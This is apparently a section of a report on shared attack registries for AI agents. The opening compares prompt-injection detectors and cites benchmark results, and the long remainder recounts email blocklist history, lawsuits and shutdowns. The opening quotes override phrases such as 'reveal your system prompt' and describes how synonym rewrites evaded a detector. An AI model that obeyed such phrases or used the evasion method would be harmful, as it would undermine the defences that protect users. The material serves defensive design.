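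Take the stored phrase "disregard prior rules", for which a perfect match scores 9. An attacker writes "disregard your prior directives". The detector gives 3 points for "disregard", takes 1 away for "your", and adds 3 for "prior" and 2 for "directives". The total is 7, and 7/9 is 0.78. The same arithmetic for this one phrase gives the following results at two thresholds:

| Text | Score | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.6 |
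|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: "disregard your prior directives" | 0.78 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Attack: "forget earlier directives" | 0.67 | Missed | Flagged |
| Staff notice: "the prior rules still apply" | 0.67 | Passed | Flagged |
| Lesson that quotes "disregard prior rules" | 1.00 | Flagged | Flagged |

Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.6 catches the second attack, but it also flags the staff notice. Raising it enough to let the lesson through would also let both reworded attacks through, because the lesson scores higher than either. To allow the lesson and still block the attacks, the software would need information besides the wording, such as where the text came from or what the agent is about to do.

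Munirathinam measured the same trade-off. Adding this detector to prompt-shield's fixed patterns raised the number of attacks caught in one public test set from 1 to 14 out of 60. It caused no new false positives among the 56 harmless texts in that set. But on 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, false positives rose from 3 (0.9%) to 13 (3.8%). The detector flagged prompts such as a request to show the instructions for a chemistry demonstration. Munirathinam plans to raise the threshold to 0.63, which would still flag the staff notice.

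### How well stored attacks catch new ones

Stored patterns work best on attacks that have to use recognisable words. Munirathinam tested prompt-shield's fixed patterns on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks that were not used to design the patterns. The patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions and about 99% of attempts to steal data, but only about 37% of subtler injections, which look like ordinary requests.

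The synonym detector performs much worse when the attacker can read its word groups. Munirathinam took 20 attacks, 19 of which the detector had caught, and rewrote them with synonyms missing from the published groups. For instance, "reveal your system prompt" became "recite your operational briefing". The rewriting required only a thesaurus and the public source code, and the detector caught none of the 20 new versions. The test was small and covered only this detector, so other defences might have stopped some of these attacks.

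Storing a description of how an attack works is more promising than storing its text. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTANTIBODY*, built a defence that learns from each attack an agent meets. Its records describe what the attacker wants, how the text tries to persuade the agent and how the request relates to the user's goal. The researchers compared this with a version that stored the exact text. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, these shares of attacks succeeded:

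| Benchmark | No defence | Exact text stored | Description stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 46.6% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| AgentDyn | 58.8% | 27.5% | 11.7% |
| LatentBoundaryBench | 99.4% | 100% | 2.5% |

Exact text helped a lot on the first two benchmarks but not at all on the third, where malicious requests closely resemble legitimate ones. The system needed few descriptions, with an average of 2.44 records stored after 80 attacks.

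But these records belonged to one user, and the system refined them with that user's corrections. Sending an internal report to an outside address may be a breach for one company and routine for another, so sharing the records could produce many more false positives. Applying a description also requires a language model to interpret each input, which takes more computation than comparing bits.

Any of these figures may overstate how well the defence works. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which injection detectors did better on standard tests than on datasets not seen in training. Attackers also change their methods. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes monitoring whether incoming attacks, as a group, have begun to differ from known ones. A registry could use such a signal to decide when to review its entries.

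### Publishing the text or only a fingerprint

Sharing an attack's full text lets reviewers reproduce the attack and narrow entries that cover too much, but it also lets attackers copy the text. This adds little risk for prompt-shield, since 52 of its 56 patterns came from attack collections and reports that were already public. The risk is greater for a new attack that a company has found in a customer's email, because other deployers may still be vulnerable and the email may contain personal data.

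Publishing only fingerprints protects the customer better, but it makes the list harder for outsiders to audit. They can run harmless texts through the same software and might discover that an entry blocks a popular newsletter, but they can't tell whether the entry came from a real attack. Attackers can also use the software to check whether a reworded attack still matches, so fingerprints are better at protecting personal data than at keeping secrets from attackers.

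There is also a technical reason to keep the original text somewhere. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined false matches in stores of reusable AI answers. Correct and incorrect matches overlapped in similarity, so no threshold could separate them, and comparing the embeddings better couldn't recover information they had lost. A defence that checked the stored text blocked between 82.0% and 98.2% of poisoned entries while rejecting 5% of valid matches. A registry that had deleted its original texts couldn't do that check.

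A registry could publish readable patterns for attacks that are already public. For new attacks, it could send subscribers fingerprints and give the redacted text to a few reviewers who work for neither the reporter nor the registry. Subscribers shouldn't use a fingerprint to block anything until one of those reviewers has read the corresponding text.

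## MAPS and Spamhaus: how email blocklists list senders and fared in court

Registries for AI agents are too new to have much of a legal record, but companies have been suing the operators of email blocklists since at least 2000. Two non-profits, Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS) and Spamhaus, were frequent defendants. MAPS, in California, ran the Realtime Blackhole List, which many large American internet providers relied on to reject mail. Spamhaus, which started in Britain, publishes the blocklists that most of the world's internet providers use most often, according to Oracle's *Important updates regarding Spamhaus, an industry blocklist*. Companies that sent or hosted bulk email sued both organisations for calling them spammers and driving away their customers. In the best-known case, the damages fell from $11.7 million to $3, but no court decided whether the listing was correct.

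### Looking up one address

Suppose a computer at 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver an email, and the operator of the receiving mail server has chosen to check senders against ZEN, a DNSBL that combines several Spamhaus lists. The address comes from an explanation of how lookups work on Egressif, a commercial site.

1. The mail server reverses the four numbers in the address, which gives 99.2.0.192.
2. It adds the name of the list, which gives 99.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org.
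3. It looks up that name in the domain name system, just as a browser looks up the name of a website.
4. If the name doesn't exist, the address is not on the list. If it does exist, the reply is a code that shows which list the address is on. For example, 127.0.0.9 stands for DROP, which covers the worst networks.
5. The mail server follows its operator's settings. It may refuse the message, treat it as more suspicious or ignore the reply.

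The wording of the email doesn't affect this, because the entry lists a source. If the server refuses the message, the sender usually gets an error notice. *Blocked by Spamhaus* reproduces a notice showing that an Outlook server rejected the message with a permanent error.

The mail server queries the blocklist each time a new sender connects, unless it has a recently stored answer for that sender. The withdrawal of a listing therefore reaches subscribers quickly, whereas with MoltThreats it can take two days.

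### What Spamhaus lists

Spamhaus keeps separate lists for different kinds of problem. It advises operators to check some when a sender connects and others when the server examines the message.

| List | What it contains | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| SBL | Addresses of spammers and of services that support them | On connection |
| CSS | Addresses that automated systems link to high-volume spam | On connection |
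| XBL | Addresses of hijacked computers | On connection |
| PBL | Addresses that should not send mail directly under their provider's policy | On connection |
| DBL | Domains with a poor reputation | When examining the message |

Internet providers can use DROP, by contrast, to block all traffic to and from the networks it lists, including visits to websites (Spam Resource, 2022).

The separation matters because an entry means something different on each list. A PBL entry doesn't imply wrongdoing, since a home broadband address can be listed without ever having sent spam. An XBL entry suggests that the owner is a victim. An SBL entry can amount to an accusation that the owner spams or helps spammers. A registry for AI agents could likewise separate sites that attack agents from honest sites where a stranger has posted an injection. It could then block a page on an honest site without accusing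 the site's owner.

For the SBL, Spamhaus looks for activity such as sending spam, hosting malicious content or hijacking blocks of internet addresses. Its policy covers addresses that "appear to Spamhaus" to be controlled by spammers, used by them or available to them. The policy therefore allows Spamhaus to list a hosting company that has sent no spam itself, and it presents each listing as Spamhaus's judgement. Team members around the world maintain the SBL day and night, according to Spamhaus's *Frequently asked questions*.

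Spamhaus also publishes the Register of Known Spam Operations (ROKSO), which names people and companies. Spam Resource describes it as Spamhaus's opinion of some of the spammers it has dealt with. It is not one of the lists that mail servers query, though the judges in the e360 case didn't always make this distinction.

### How an address comes off the list

Removing a Spamhaus listing is free, and Egressif quotes a warning that anyone who offers to do it for a fee is running a scam. According to Warmy, a company that sells email delivery services, the owner of an address on the automated CSS list can request removal through a web page. For an SBL entry, the owner must contact the team that made it, and can take a dispute to a separate review team.

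InterLIR (2023), a company that deals in internet addresses, notes that only the owner of the addresses or the internet provider can ask for removal from the SBL. It also warns that Spamhaus may list a whole block of 256 addresses because of links to a spammer. A small business that rents one of those addresses and has sent no spam would then lose its email and have to persuade its provider to appeal.

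Spamhaus can also warn a sender through an "informational only" listing, which Oracle tells its customers does not cause any blocking. The sender gets a chance to fix the problem, and a mistaken warning does little harm.

### The suits against MAPS

MAPS faced several lawsuits within a few months. In July 2000, Computerworld (2000) reported that a federal judge in Chicago had issued a temporary restraining order, which barred MAPS from listing Yesmail until the court could hear more. Yesmail was a marketing company with 12 million email accounts in its database, and MAPS wanted it to email only people who had signed up and then confirmed by replying to a message. The parties disagreed about how much consent a sender needs, which evidence about Yesmail's emails could not have settled.

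In August a judge refused a similar order to Harris Interactive, an online research company. According to a MAPS spokesperson quoted in Schonwald's *MAPS Wins First-Round in Spam Case* (2000), the judge found the harm to the business less serious than Harris had alleged. Internet News' *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS* (2000) reports that in November another marketing company, Exactis, won an order against being listed. These rulings on temporary orders are weak evidence of who would have won at trial.

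The case of Media3, a web hosting company in Massachusetts, came closer to addressing whether a listing was true. MAPS had listed a block of Media3's addresses because some of its customers sold software for sending bulk email and harvesting addresses. Slashdot's *MAPS RBL Is Now Censorware (Updated)* reports that MAPS told Media3 to close certain sites and ban such software in its terms of service. Slashdot objected that blocking a website that sells the software doesn't stop any spam. This criticism of the entry's scope is fair, although MAPS presumably hoped to pressure the host.

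Media3 sued, partly for defamation, and asked for a preliminary injunction to keep it off the list until trial. The court refused in January 2001, mainly because the judge doubted that MAPS had defamed Media3 by calling it "spam-friendly". *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List* (McCullagh, 2001) quotes the judge's explanation that "the statement appears to be accurate". MAPS had a public file of evidence on Media3, which Slashdot invited its readers to check.

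This was only a preliminary view, and the case settled before a verdict. Internet News' *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* (2001) reports that MAPS agreed in August 2001 to take Media3's mail servers off the list. The terms were confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Media3 had changed its practices or MAPS had given in because of the cost of the lawsuit.

### e360 sues Spamhaus, and Spamhaus walks out

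e360 Insight, a marketing company near Chicago run by David Linhardt, sent more than 6.6 billion emails between 2003 and 2008. Spamhaus listed both the company and Linhardt, and in 2006 they sued on three grounds:

- Defamation: Spamhaus had made a false statement that damaged their reputation.
- Interference with contracts: Spamhaus had caused existing customers to leave.
- Interference with prospective economic advantage: Spamhaus had cost them future business that they could reasonably expect.

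In *E360 INSIGHT v. the Spamhaus Project*, Ripple (2007), writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, describes ROKSO as a "3 strikes list" of senders that at least three internet providers had dropped for breaking their terms of use. e360 said that no provider had ever dropped it for this reason. Three termination letters could have largely settled whether e360 met the standard for listing, but the courts never got to examine such evidence.

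Spamhaus at first answered the complaint with fourteen defences, including that an Illinois court had no power over a British organisation. A month later its lawyer told Judge Charles Kocoras that Spamhaus no longer wanted to take part in the case. Kocoras warned that Spamhaus would certainly lose, and he entered a default, which means the court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations because the defendant doesn't contest them.

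Spamhaus (2011) later blamed a procedural blunder by its law firm, but the transcript suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The lawyer told Kocoras that Spamhaus knew a default judgment was a real possibility and was prepared to take that risk. Lawyers who took over the case said that Spamhaus had received conflicting advice.

On 13 September 2006, Kocoras awarded e360 the $11,715,000 that Linhardt had asked for. He also ordered Spamhaus not to list e360 again without clear and convincing evidence that the company had broken American law. Spamhaus had to keep a notice on its website for six months saying that e360 was not a spammer.

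Spamhaus didn't comply. e360 then asked the court to order either ICANN, which coordinates internet names, or Tucows, the company through which Spamhaus had registered its domain, to suspend spamhaus.org. In *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project*, Kocoras (2006) refused the request in October for two reasons. First, ICANN and Tucows were not parties to the case, and nothing showed that they were acting with Spamhaus. Second, suspension would have stopped all of Spamhaus's lawful online activities. CircleID pointed out that ICANN also lacked the contractual power to deactivate a domain.

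Suspending spamhaus.org could have disabled the blocklists for everyone who relied on them, about 650 million email users at the time, because mail servers check the lists by looking up names that end in that domain. A registry for AI agents that depends on a single domain would have the same weakness.

### From $11,715,000 to $3

Each award fell for a different reason.

| Date | Award | Basis | Why it fell |
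|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | $11,715,000 | Linhardt's written statement | It didn't establish the losses with reasonable certainty |
| June 2010 | $27,002 | One month's payments from three customers, plus $2 | The payments were revenue, not profit |
| September 2011 | $3 | $1 for each of the three claims | |

The appeals court upheld Spamhaus's liability in 2007. Spamhaus had objected to the court's jurisdiction and then dropped the objection, so it couldn't revive it after losing. But a default doesn't prove how much the plaintiff lost. Linhardt's statement identified contracts e360 had lost but didn't show that they would have been profitable if Spamhaus hadn't listed the company.

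Most of the original award, $9,250,000, was for damage to the company's value. According to Kocoras (2010), in *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project*, Linhardt calculated this figure by valuing 45 million email addresses at 25 cents each, or $11,250,000, and subtracting the $2,000,000 he thought the company was worth after the listing. Another company had asked 25 cents each for addresses that it owned. There was no evidence that anybody had paid that price, and e360 only leased or licensed most of its addresses.

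The appeals court also cancelled the injunction. Kocoras had not examined whether e360 needed one, and the injunction went far beyond what the default judgment could justify. The default established only that the spammer label was false when Spamhaus first applied it. If Spamhaus later found new evidence, it could list e360 again, and e360 would have to bring a new case. The injunction also replaced Spamhaus's own criteria, which concerned providers' terms of use, with a test of whether e360 had broken the law. Ripple noted that orders against future speech raise sensitive First Amendment questions, but he did not resolve them.

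When the case returned to Kocoras, Linhardt raised his claim to $135 million, lowered it to $122 million and asked for $30 million at the end of the trial. e360 had made less than $332,000 in total profit. Kocoras accepted only that three customers, who together paid $27,000 a month, had left because of the listing. He awarded one month of those payments instead of the 48 Linhardt wanted, because long contracts were unusual in the industry, and added $1 for each of the other two claims.

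The appeals court found even that amount too high. In *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, Hamilton (2011) points out that a company that loses sales also saves costs. e360 argued that its revenue was all profit because it had already sent the emails, but Linhardt admitted that it owed royalties whenever an email brought in money. Since e360 had given no evidence of how much would have been left after costs, the court ordered the minimum of $1 per claim.

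Spamhaus called the result a victory. Financially it was, but Spamhaus remained liable on all three claims. Neither the $3 award nor the default shows whether the listing was true. Spamhaus says that e360 hid behind shell companies and sent much of its mail through hijacked computers. It also reports that another federal judge called e360 a spammer in a case against the internet provider Comcast. If so, Spamhaus may well have been right about e360, but it gave up the chance to prove it in its own case. The courts also never decided whether the listing was a protected opinion or whether Spamhaus could have used statutory immunity. ClickZ's *OptInRealBig Denied Injunction in Case Against SpamCop* reports that this immunity helped another anti-spam service, SpamCop, defeat a request for an injunction.

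### Later cases in England and Nebraska

Two American email marketers, Craig Ames and Rob McGee, sued Spamhaus in England in 2014. This time Spamhaus defended itself. It failed to get the claims dismissed early, but the two men later dropped the case and paid Spamhaus's legal costs. Again, no court ruled on whether the listing was true.

DatabaseUSA, a marketing data company in Nebraska, discovered in May 2017 that Spamhaus had put it on a blocklist. Spamhaus removed the company that November and then listed it again. The company followed the removal procedure and asked repeatedly for an explanation. In June 2019 Spamhaus replied that the domain matched several criteria for the DBL but said it did not discuss those criteria.

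DatabaseUSA sued, and Spamhaus didn't appear in court. Judge Joseph Bataillon's May 2020 judgment, which The Internet Patrol reproduces, closely followed the e360 rulings. He rejected a claim for $18 million because it rested on lost revenue and an estimated fall in the company's value. He also refused an injunction that would have kept DatabaseUSA off the list until Spamhaus convinced the court that the company belonged there.

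DatabaseUSA then asked for $1 and a narrower injunction, and in July 2020 Bataillon granted much of the request. The order, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Injunction in Libel Case Against the Spamhaus Project*, required Spamhaus to publish a statement that the listing had been wrongful. Spamhaus could list the company again only if it explained why and told the company how to get off the list.

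The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, argues that precedent doesn't allow a court to force Spamhaus to publish a retraction and justify future entries, as the order does. It also says an English court probably wouldn't enforce the order. Spamhaus says it has no presence in the United States and doesn't recognise American court orders against it. Whatever the order's legal merits, it is reasonable for a blocklist to explain its entries voluntarily, since DatabaseUSA had spent two years trying to get off a list without learning what it was supposed to have done.

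### Is a listing only advice?

Blocklist operators often argue that they don't block anyone. Very Good Email's *How blocklists work…* makes this argument on behalf of Spamhaus. Mail servers use the lists voluntarily. A server looks up Spamhaus's opinion of an address, and the server's operator decides what to do with the email. MAPS made a related property argument, which McCullagh found convincing, that a spammer has no right to make other people's computers accept its messages.

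Some evidence from the e360 trial seems to support this division of roles. Linhardt had assumed that if a domain returned one error message mentioning Spamhaus, it blocked all of e360's mail for the whole year. But in 2006, people at 19 of the 100 domains he had identified as Spamhaus users received e360's emails and clicked on them. Those 19 domains held 59% of e360's active addresses. Their operators may have decided not to follow Spamhaus on e360. Or their servers may have enforced every entry, and e360 sent some emails from addresses that Spamhaus hadn't listed yet. The trial evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

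An operator usually chooses a blocklist once, when setting up the mail server. After that, the software can reject every listed sender without anyone looking at the email or the reason for the listing. Oracle warns its customers that most receiving domains will block them if Spamhaus lists them. A wrongly listed company can't negotiate with thousands of mail operators, so its only practical remedy is to get the entry corrected.

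The argument also helps more against a claim of interference than against a claim of defamation. Interference requires proof that the defendant caused the loss, so Spamhaus could reply that the mail operators' decisions caused it. Defamation concerns the statement itself, so falsely reporting to thousands of operators that a company sends spam harms the company's reputation even if each operator is free to ignore the warning. Calling the entry an opinion may not help if readers take it as a statement of fact.

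Hamilton wrote that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email", but only to explain why its employees were unlikely to know how many of e360's emails had failed to arrive. Spamhaus offered the list for free and didn't record who used it. The remark didn't reduce Spamhaus's liability, which the default had already settled.

Unlike a DNSBL's codes, MoltThreats entries can include an instruction to block, so the maintainers would find it harder to describe them as mere advice. A registry that wants deployers to decide should send them the evidence and the category, and let them choose how to respond to each category.

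### What to record at the moment of listing

A maintainer can't know which entry will end up in court or in an appeal years later. The cases suggest keeping a record of the following for every entry:

- The date and the list. Ripple dates e360's listing to December 2003, while Kocoras writes that it began in 2006. Ripple discusses ROKSO, but Spamhaus says that it repeatedly put e360's addresses on the SBL. Both dates could be right if they refer to different entries.
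- The rule, as it stood that day. ROKSO's three-strikes rule gave e360 something specific to dispute. DatabaseUSA couldn't dispute criteria that Spamhaus wouldn't disclose.
- The evidence, in a form that still exists if the sender deletes the original. For an AI agent registry, this means a dated copy of the page or message containing the attack.
- The reason for the scope. If MAPS listed 256 addresses because of a few websites, it should have written down why a narrower entry would not have been enough.
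- The person who approved the entry. e360 tried to find out who had made the decision at Spamhaus, but asked the court for help too late.
- The conditions for removal, and the date of every removal and new listing.

Law professor Jonathan Ezor has argued for similar safeguards. In a short paper summarised in Goldman's *Ezor on Email Blocklists*, he recommends objective criteria, an appeals process and narrow listings. Ezor's *Busting Blocks* (2011) goes further and calls for a law that would require more care from blocklist operators and guarantee wrongly listed senders access to the courts.

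Maintainers don't have to publish everything they record. Spamhaus kept the detailed detection criteria for its DBL secret, perhaps because spammers could use them to avoid being listed. But the owner of a listed site needs at least the allegation, the date and the conditions for removal. The registry can usually tell the owner what happened without revealing how it found out.

The wording of the allegation also matters. Media3 could dispute being called "spam-friendly", and e360 could dispute being called a "spammer". Suppose an AI agent registry finds a hidden instruction on the site that offers free invoice templates. Calling the site malicious would accuse its owner of something the maintainer may not be able to prove. A safer entry would be: "On 3 March at 14:10, this page contained a hidden instruction to forward the user's email. We do not know who put it there." A saved copy of the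 page would be enough to support that statement, and the owner could get the entry removed by deleting the instruction.

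## ORBS, SORBS, UCEPROTECT and Osirusoft: overbroad, paid and abandoned email lists

MAPS and Spamhaus mostly fought companies they had accused of spamming or helping spammers, but other email blocklists harmed people whom nobody had accused of anything. Their operators listed whole networks because of a few bad addresses, charged for removals, or abandoned a list while thousands of mail servers still relied on it. In 2012 a group of anti-spam researchers published guidelines against most of these practices, but nobody has to follow them.

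### ORBS: listing servers that refused a test

Alan Brown ran the Open Relay Behavior-modification System (ORBS), one of the first DNSBLs, in New Zealand until 2001. It was supposed to list open relays, mail servers that forward messages from anyone to anyone. Spammers used them to hide where their mail came from. According to heise online's *Blocked out*, open relays were at times the largest source of spam.

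Brown looked for open relays by sending test messages through other people's servers, without asking and sometimes repeatedly. The tests delayed mail at some companies, especially those with hundreds of addresses. Brown also listed servers he couldn't test. Some of them may have been open relays, but blocking a test is poor evidence of that, because a careful operator has good reasons to block uninvited probes.

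Two internet providers that had blocked the tests, Xtra and Actrix, sued when Brown refused to remove them from ORBS. They had reportedly also kept relaying spam, so listing them may have been justified. But Brown was ill and short of money. He closed ORBS, sold his own internet provider to cover the costs, and had to state that he had listed the two companies inappropriately.

Several groups that had kept copies of ORBS's data retested the open relays and published replacement lists. These lists worked well enough that spammers moved on to other kinds of insecure server. The groups could retest the relays because anyone can repeat the test for an open relay, but they had no way to check entries based only on Brown's inability to test a server.

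### UCEPROTECT: from one address to a whole network

UCEPROTECT publishes three lists, each broader than the last. Level 1 contains single addresses, mostly ones that have sent email to its spam traps, which are email addresses that no person uses and so nobody can have asked for the mail they receive. Level 2 covers a provider's whole block of addresses once too many of them are on Level 1. Level 3 covers a whole autonomous system, which is a network under one administration, such as a hosting company's. MxToolbox's *How do I get off UCEPROTECT* calls Level 3 "the ultimate guilt-by-association". According to Suped's *Should I worry about being on UCEPROTECTL2 or UCEPROTECTL3 blocklists*, a network goes on Level 3 if it has at least 50 Level 1 incidents in seven days and a spam score of 50 or higher.

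Suppose a hosting company has 25,600 addresses in 100 blocks of 256, and rents each address to a different customer. In one week 51 customers send spam, 12 of them from the same block. That block goes on Level 2, and then all the company's addresses go on Level 3.

| Lists that a mail server uses | Spammers blocked | Innocent customers blocked | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 51 | 0 | 0% |
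| Levels 1 and 2 | 51 | 244 | 83% |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 51 | 25,549 | 99.8% |

Level 2 adds 244 innocent customers and Level 3 another 25,305. Neither blocks any more of that week's known spammers.

These proportions are realistic. In *listed in UCEProtect level 3 blacklist*, a provider wrote that its whole network was on Level 3 because of about 0.2% of its addresses. Sucuri's *UCEPROTECT Scam* reports that UCEPROTECT listed 2,404,096 addresses belonging to one host because of 937 spam emails in a week. Even if each email came from a different address, more than 99.9% of the listed addresses had sent none of them. Sucuri, a website security company, is not neutral, because UCEPROTECT had listed its addresses too.

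The number of addresses also overstates the amount of lost mail. Many of the addresses never send email, as Sucuri complained, and it is unclear how many large mail services use UCEPROTECT. The provider with about 0.2% of its addresses on Level 1 believed that Yahoo, AOL and Microsoft did. Contabo's *Why is My IP Address Blacklisted by UCEPROTECT?* tells the hosting company's customers that Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo don't use it. Intra2net's *Results for dnsbl-2.uceprotect.net* (2026) reports an overlap of about 80% between Level 2 and Spamhaus's ZEN list. A mail server that already used ZEN would probably have blocked most of the same senders without Level 2, which limits both the harm and the benefit of adding it.

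One argument for listing more than the known spammers is that a spammer who loses one address can rent another from the same host, and a network-wide entry will already cover it. The entry also puts pressure on the host, whose honest customers may complain or leave. SORBS, a list that Michelle Sullivan founded in Australia in 2001, openly used this argument for its "escalated" listings of whole networks, saying that some providers don't care about spam. UCEPROTECT calls its Level 3 a "boycottlist", in a passage that a customer copied into *Why is Oracle Responsys listed level 3 at UceProtect ?*. The pressure can work. Contabo says it immediately made changes to meet UCEPROTECT's new policy, but it also tells its customers that it has no influence over removal from the list and can't estimate when it will happen.

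UCEPROTECT doesn't recommend blocking mail based on Level 3 alone. HetrixTools (2021) quotes its warning that the list "probably will cause collateral damage to innocent users" if mail servers use it that way. It suggests adding 2 points to a message's spam score, where 5 points mark the message as spam. A message from a listed network is then marked as spam only if it has at least 3 points for other reasons. A registry for AI agents could treat site-wide entries the same way, as evidence that never blocks anything on its own.

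### Paying to get off a list

SORBS used to require a $50 donation to charity before it would remove an address from its spam list. Apache SpamAssassin's *DNS Blocklists* calls this a delisting fee and says that SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, left that list out of its default settings because of the fee.

A Level 1 entry on UCEPROTECT expires for free after seven days without further abuse, or the address's owner can pay for "express delisting". Prices quoted in a dispute among European network operators were 89 Swiss francs (about $100) for Level 1, 249 for Level 2 and 449 for Level 3. UCEPROTECT explains that expiry needs no manual work, whereas outside companies process the express orders. It warns owners to fix the problem before paying, because otherwise the address will probably be listed again.

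In that dispute, *UCEPROTECT DNSBL possibly abusive practice and RIPEStat Blacklist entries widget*, one participant said the practice looked a lot like extortion because the criteria were so weak that most big European hosts ended up on Level 3. Another replied that nobody has to pay and that subscribers can judge for themselves whether the list is useful.

Selling fast removals creates a conflict of interest even though nobody has to pay. The operator earns removal fees only when owners can't wait for their entries to expire. A spammer can often abandon a listed address and rent another, but a company that has to send invoices this week may prefer to pay, even if it did nothing wrong. Wrong entries could therefore earn more than correct ones. Subscribers have no easy way to rule out that UCEPROTECT lists anyone for the money, though the incentive doesn't show that it does.

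The problem is worse at the broader levels, where owners can't fix the cause themselves. UCEPROTECT tells some of them that they are not responsible for the listing. The provider in *listed in UCEProtect level 3 blacklist* could pay about 500 euros or wait a week, but waiting would help only if none of its addresses hit a spam trap during that week.

SORBS's donation rule gave the operator less to gain, because the money went to charity. A wrongly listed owner still lost $50, though.

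SORBS closed in 2024, so its rule no longer applies. UCEPROTECT still lets entries expire for free and sells express removal, according to Suped's *Is UCEProtect a legitimate blacklist for email marketing and who uses it*. Spamhaus removes entries for free.

### Osirusoft and AHBL: every address on the list

Joe Jared ran a DNSBL at relays.osirusoft.com, which SpamAssassin and other filters used. In August 2003 attackers were flooding its servers with traffic. In *Osirusoft Blacklists The World*, NSXDavid describes finding a site on the list and being unable to appeal because of the attack. Jared told NSXDavid by phone that everyone needed to stop using Osirusoft and that he was going to blacklist "the world", which he apparently did that evening.

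He needed only one record, which jlewis (2003), in *relays.osirusoft.com*, reconstructed for other network operators. It was a wildcard, a record that answers for every name that has no record of its own. An unattended mail server would have reacted as follows:

1. A message arrives from 192.0.2.99, an address that nobody has ever listed. The server looks up 99.2.0.192.relays.osirusoft.com.
2. Normally that name wouldn't exist, and the server would accept the message. Now the wildcard supplies an answer, 127.0.0.2.
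3. This is the usual code for a listed address. Egressif quotes the technical description of DNSBLs, which tells software to treat any address it receives in reply as a listing.
4. The server refuses the message, and then every other message, whoever sent it.

The server is working as its operator configured it, so it reports no fault. The senders get the error notices, while the operator may notice only that the inbox is quiet. Jared's record included a message asking people to stop using the list, but nobody reads the logs on an unattended server. Other computers could also store each answer for 24 hours, so some mail would have kept bouncing for a day even if Jared had changed his mind.

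Updating the software took longer. On 3 September, Bergman (2003) reported that a version of SpamAssassin supplied with Red Hat's operating system still consulted Osirusoft and hung when checking a message.

The Abusive Hosts Blocking List (AHBL) ended the same way, but with much more warning. *Status of dnsbl.ahbl.org* (2014) reports that AHBL's administrator, Brielle Bruns, announced the closure on 26 March 2014. According to Vamsoft's *DNSBL AHBL shuts down* (2014), the list contained no addresses from 29 March. Many mail servers kept querying it. Bruns published a list of the networks responsible, and Hooker passed it on to operators in New Zealand in *Wildcarding of AHBL public DNSbl lists on Jan 1st*. *Reminder* (2014) reproduces Bruns's last notice, dated 26 December. On 1 January 2015, AHBL began returning every address as listed.

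### Does listing everyone make users stop?

Jared explained on the OsiruSoft website that queries kept hitting his company's network at an enormous rate and that "no response means that the problem gets ignored". Martin (2003), in *Osirusoft spam list dead*, defended him by citing an earlier list that had failed by approving everything. People were still querying it years after they were supposed to have stopped. Someone who has run a list for free can fairly complain if strangers' neglected servers keep using up network capacity.

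But the evidence that this method works is weak. John Levine, who wrote the technical description of DNSBLs, reported in a CircleID article that some mail servers were querying a misspelled version of his own list's name. He answered "listed" to all of them for several years, with an insulting message attached, and the queries kept coming as fast as ever. As far as he knew, AHBL's change hadn't helped much either.

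Word to the Wise's *AHBL Wildcards the Internet* (2015) explains that many servers only add a blocklist's answer to a spam score, so most mail still arrives and nobody investigates. Others run without any maintenance until the hardware dies. Listing every address gets attention mainly where a server rejects mail outright and somebody complains. In those cases, senders and recipients who never chose the list lose mail because of the operator's neglect.

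Levine nevertheless came to favour listing everyone, to force the owners of old systems to fix them. He also proposed a remedy that doesn't require blocking any mail. By convention, every DNSBL lists the test address 127.0.0.2 and never lists 127.0.0.1, so software can check whether a list still works:

| State of the list | 127.0.0.2 | 127.0.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Listed | Not listed |
| Emptied or switched off | Not listed or no answer | Not listed or no answer |
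| Lists everyone | Listed | Listed |

A mail server could run this check weekly and ignore any list that failed it. That would have protected Osirusoft's subscribers within a week, whatever Jared did. An agent's software could check a registry the same way, using one test item that the registry always lists and one that it never lists.

### Two quieter closures: NJABL and SORBS

The operators of Not Just Another Bogus List (NJABL) closed it in stages. By 1 March 2013 they had emptied the list, which let all mail through. They then gave subscribers time to remove it from their settings, and by 29 April they had pointed its lookups at an unused part of the internet. Servers that still queried NJABL waited for replies that never came. The delay gave those servers' operators a hint without blocking any mail.

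Then, in January 2019, NJABL's domain registration expired. Word to the Wise's *It's a new year, do you know what your filters are doing?* (2019) reports that domain squatters took over the name and set up a wildcard, which answers every lookup under the domain with the same address. Speculators commonly do this to send visitors to a "for sale" page, but mail servers still using NJABL treated any such answer as a listing. One administrator, who had configured NJABL years earlier, learned of the problem when people phoned to say that his server was rejecting their mail. He fixed it by removing NJABL. In January 2024 another squatter took the domain, and the servers still using the list rejected all mail again.

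NJABL closed carefully but still ended in the same failure as Osirusoft, because nobody kept renewing a domain name. A signed feed like prompt-shield's would offer some protection, since the domain's new owner wouldn't have the key needed to sign entries.

SORBS closed on 5 June 2024. Techzine's *Proofpoint discontinues anti-spam service SORBS* (2024) reports that its owner, the security company Proofpoint, removed the data from all 18 SORBS lists. Sullivan (2024), in *sorbs is gone*, wrote that the domain would move to dedicated "decommissioning" servers within a few weeks. Keeping control of the domain was important because, according to heise online, spammers were trying to get it.

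SORBS closed with very little notice. Sullivan wrote that the closure was effective "immediately(ish)", and *Status of dnsbl.sorbs.net* (2024) found no sign of it on SORBS's own website. Subscribers had to find a replacement quickly, but an emptied list doesn't cause any mail to be rejected.

### RFC 6471: the rules for operators

*Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (RFC 6471; Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) describes how to run a list well. It records the consensus of the Anti-Spam Research Group, part of the Internet Research Task Force. It uses "must" for its firmest rules and "should" for those that allow exceptions.

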